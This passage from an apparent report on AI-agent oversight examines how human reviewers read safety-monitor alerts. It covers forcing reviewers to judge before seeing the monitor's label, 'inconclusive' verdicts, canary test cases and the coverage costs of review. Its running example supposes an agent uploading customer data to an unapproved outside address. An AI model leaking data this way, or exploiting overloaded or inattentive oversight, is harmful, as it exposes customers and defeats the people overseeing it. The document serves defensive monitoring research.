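No published experiment seems to have tested such a record on monitor alerts. People miss more fakes when fakes are rare, so a reviewer who reads that most of these alerts were harmless may look less carefully. It may therefore be better to show the counts only after the reviewer has given a first answer.

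### Naming what would rule out an innocent reading

The original paragraph is written to support one conclusion. But the outside address might belong to a contractor who prints the company's reports, and the agent might have compressed the file because it was large. The rebuilt alert includes questions that could rule out this innocent explanation: "Is the address on the list of approved contractors? Does the report need home addresses?" Each question links to the document with the answer, because people are more likely to check when it is quick to do so.

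Reviewers may not think of such questions themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a defect.

The kind of question may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

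People who looked for assumptions over-relied on the AI least and did not find the work more demanding. But the difference was clear only against the what-if group, and the advantage over people who answered no questions could be due to chance. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful. The result is a reason to look for the assumptions behind the alert, such as that the address is unapproved, but it is weak evidence that asking any question is better than asking none.

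### Holding back the label

Labels can influence even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

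Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its mistake 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

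The forcing designs only partly undid the harm from wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with a forcing design and 49% with no AI. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that these designs also made people rely less on correct suggestions.

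Later experiments in other settings tested having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), Dong Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to one of three procedures and analysed the results of 218. Two of the groups received AI advice on 12 classroom scenarios, and half of it was misleading. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw an AI's findings either immediately or after making their own diagnosis.

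| Task | AI wrong, seen immediately | AI wrong, forcing design | AI right, seen immediately | AI right, forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (three designs) | 8% | 27% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Classroom scenarios | 37% | 54% | 66% | 65% |
| Animal X-rays | 62% | 66% | 96% | 94% |

The figures for meals where the AI was right can be calculated from the other averages. The X-ray row covers only findings that radiologists tend to agree on.

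The one-point loss among the teachers could be chance, but a loss of about 12 points would also fit the data. On the meals, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Most alerts like the one about the upload are false, so they easily meet that condition. However, the few correct alerts matter most, and judging first could make a reviewer more likely to dismiss one.

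The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output did not take measurably longer, but they hardly used the AI afterwards. Although it was more accurate than they were, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings, about 5% of the ones where they had disagreed with it.

People can also abandon a correct first answer after seeing an AI's assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing its assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the people who had judged first then saw the assessment, only 43% of them gave the right final answer. Ten of the 74 adopted the AI's answer, and 32 chose a "medium" probability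 of guilt.

Forcing functions don't always help. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomised trial in medicine that didn't involve AI, found no benefit, possibly because participants didn't engage with the tool.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the small differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its alerts by user satisfaction could therefore easily choose badly. But it can't ignore what users dislike either, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks disabled.

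For the upload, the reviewer would choose "allow", "block" or "can't tell" before seeing the monitor's label, and the system would save that answer.

| Before the reviewer answers | After the reviewer answers |
|---|---|
| "Flagged: upload of customer data to an outside address" | Score: 0.93, a suspicion rating and not a probability |
| The four logged actions, with a link to the full log | Past alerts at this score: 14 real leaks, 171 harmless, 15 unresolved |
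| "Is the address on the list of approved contractors?" | The monitor's label, "likely data theft" |
| "Does the report need home addresses?" | The monitor's written reasons |

The reviewer still knows from the word "Flagged" that the monitor objected, so this first answer is less independent than in the experiments. Two changes might help, though both are guesses. Mixing in some unflagged actions could make the first answer more independent, but would take more time. A second person could also look at any case where the reviewer wants to change their answer after seeing the label, which might prevent the retreat from first answers that Agudo and colleagues observed.

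### When the verdict is "inconclusive"

Sometimes a monitor shouldn't give a label. If it can't open a compressed file, for example, reporting "inconclusive" is more honest than reporting a score of 0.5.

The meaning of an inconclusive verdict depends on which cases receive it. If harmful and harmless uploads are equally likely to receive it, the verdict is no evidence either way. For example, if 5% of all uploads are harmful, an inconclusive one still has a 5% chance of being harmful, and a reader who takes "inconclusive" to mean a 50% chance overestimates the risk tenfold. In other cases the verdict is weak evidence. An "unclear" result from OpenAI's discontinued text classifier, for instance, was weak evidence of a human author.

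No published experiment appears to have tested how people read an "inconclusive" verdict from a detector or monitor. The closest is a study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which one group saw the AI's confidence only when that confidence was low. This group did no better than people who saw the same suggestions and explanations without the confidence information. In the Google DeepMind study, people followed wrong labels even when they could see that the AI's confidence was low. In both studies, the AI still gave an answer. Removing the answer may work better than adding a warning to it, but this is untested.

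An inconclusive category can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a detector gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its vendor reclassifies 30 hard cases, half of them errors, as inconclusive. The detector is now right on 65 of the remaining 70, or 93%, but people have 30 more cases to settle. Readers therefore need to know how often the tool gives no answer. They also need to know why it gave none in a particular case, because the next step depends on the reason. If the monitor couldn't open the file, the reviewer can ask for an uncompressed copy. If the evidence is mixed, the reviewer may have to ask the employee.

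### Training on the tool's mistakes

People can learn when to doubt a tool only if they find out when it was wrong. In the experiments with chat assistants, people adjusted how much they relied on the assistant to match its record only when they got feedback. This suggests training reviewers on old alerts with known outcomes and having them judge each alert before they learn whether the monitor was right.

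There is little direct evidence for such training. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* mentions an intervention in which learning by observation reduced people's biases and made them take more advice. But the advice in that research came from people, and taking more advice helps only if the advice is usually good.

The choice of practice cases probably matters. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and the radiologists then followed many wrong ones. A vendor's demonstration that shows only successes could have the same effect. For the upload alert, reviewers should practise on real leaks, false alarms and leaks that the monitor missed.

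### Planting test cases

A company can check whether its reviewers still catch mistakes by adding cases whose answers it already knows. For example, it might insert a fake upload to an unapproved address, set up so that no data leaves the company if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic ran a test like this with a dangerous command, and most of the testers approved the command.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend such planted cases, which they call canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for scientific work, in which reviewers first work out the answer independently and keep a verified reference, and someone then introduces a single known error. Neither work tests whether its method improves reviewers' performance.

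The results apply only to the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A test of human reviewers has the same limits. A reviewer who blocks every planted leak may still miss a leak in which the agent left out a required approval, or may also be blocking harmless uploads.

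Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted leaks has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Planting cases also makes leaks more common, which may make reviewers more attentive during the test and so raise their scores above their normal performance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse such data to judge employees, and that a measure can stop being a good one when people work towards it.

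### Sensible advice without a test

Stating both the false positive rate and the false negative rate would at least give readers the information they need. The deepfake experiment with invented detectors gave people only the false positive rate, and they may have guessed the false negative rate. But no study described here has tested whether people decide better when they see both, and most people are bad at combining such rates.

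The human rights organisation WITNESS wants tools to state the conditions under which they fail. Few people would probably read this information on a help page, since about half the people who could open a table of probability ranges never did. A warning that appears only when it applies, such as "This monitor can't read compressed files", seems more likely to help the person reviewing the upload.

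Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone who benefits from approval act as a reviewer. They suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, which could mean that reviewers' attention is fading. These ideas are based on research about fatigue and automation, but nobody has shown how much they would improve the review of AI agents.

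### The cost in coverage

The main objection to these changes is that they slow reviewers down, so fewer alerts get reviewed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene as one of the dangers of such systems. If each alert takes twice as long to review, a team may have to leave half of them unread.

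In the experiment with approval prompts, reviewers caught 45% of unsafe requests in a median of 16 seconds when given a short description, and about 76% in 33 seconds when given linked evidence. If reviewing alerts took about as long, a team with 400 alerts a day and two hours to review them could get through all of them using short descriptions, but only roughly 220 using linked evidence.

| How the team uses two hours | Alerts reviewed | Share of harmful actions caught |
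|---|---|---|
| Short description for every alert | 400 | 45% |
| Linked evidence for alerts chosen at random | 218 | 41% |
| Linked evidence for 47 high-stakes alerts, short description for the rest | 400 | 60% |

The last row assumes that half of the harmful actions are among the 47 high-stakes alerts. The objection is therefore right about slowing down every review, but reviewers can catch more harmful actions by carefully reviewing a few well-chosen alerts, and still read every alert. Reviewers would catch less in practice than in that experiment, where half the requests were unsafe.

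The benefit depends on how the company chooses those alerts. If the 47 alerts contained no more than a proportional share of the harmful actions, the team would catch 49%, barely more than with short descriptions alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, probably because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases.

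A company can also choose which alert to show based on the action's possible consequences instead of the monitor's score. Sending customer data outside the company is hard to undo, so the upload would get the full rebuilt alert even at a score of 0.4. Renaming a draft file would get a short prompt or none. This rule fails when a dangerous action looks routine, as when an agent puts raw invoices in a file called report.csv. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many cases and corrects the system itself. A company could investigate a random sample of its low-stakes actions every week to find dangerous ones the rule missed. That would be too late to stop the leaks in the sample, but it could show which kinds of action need the full alert.
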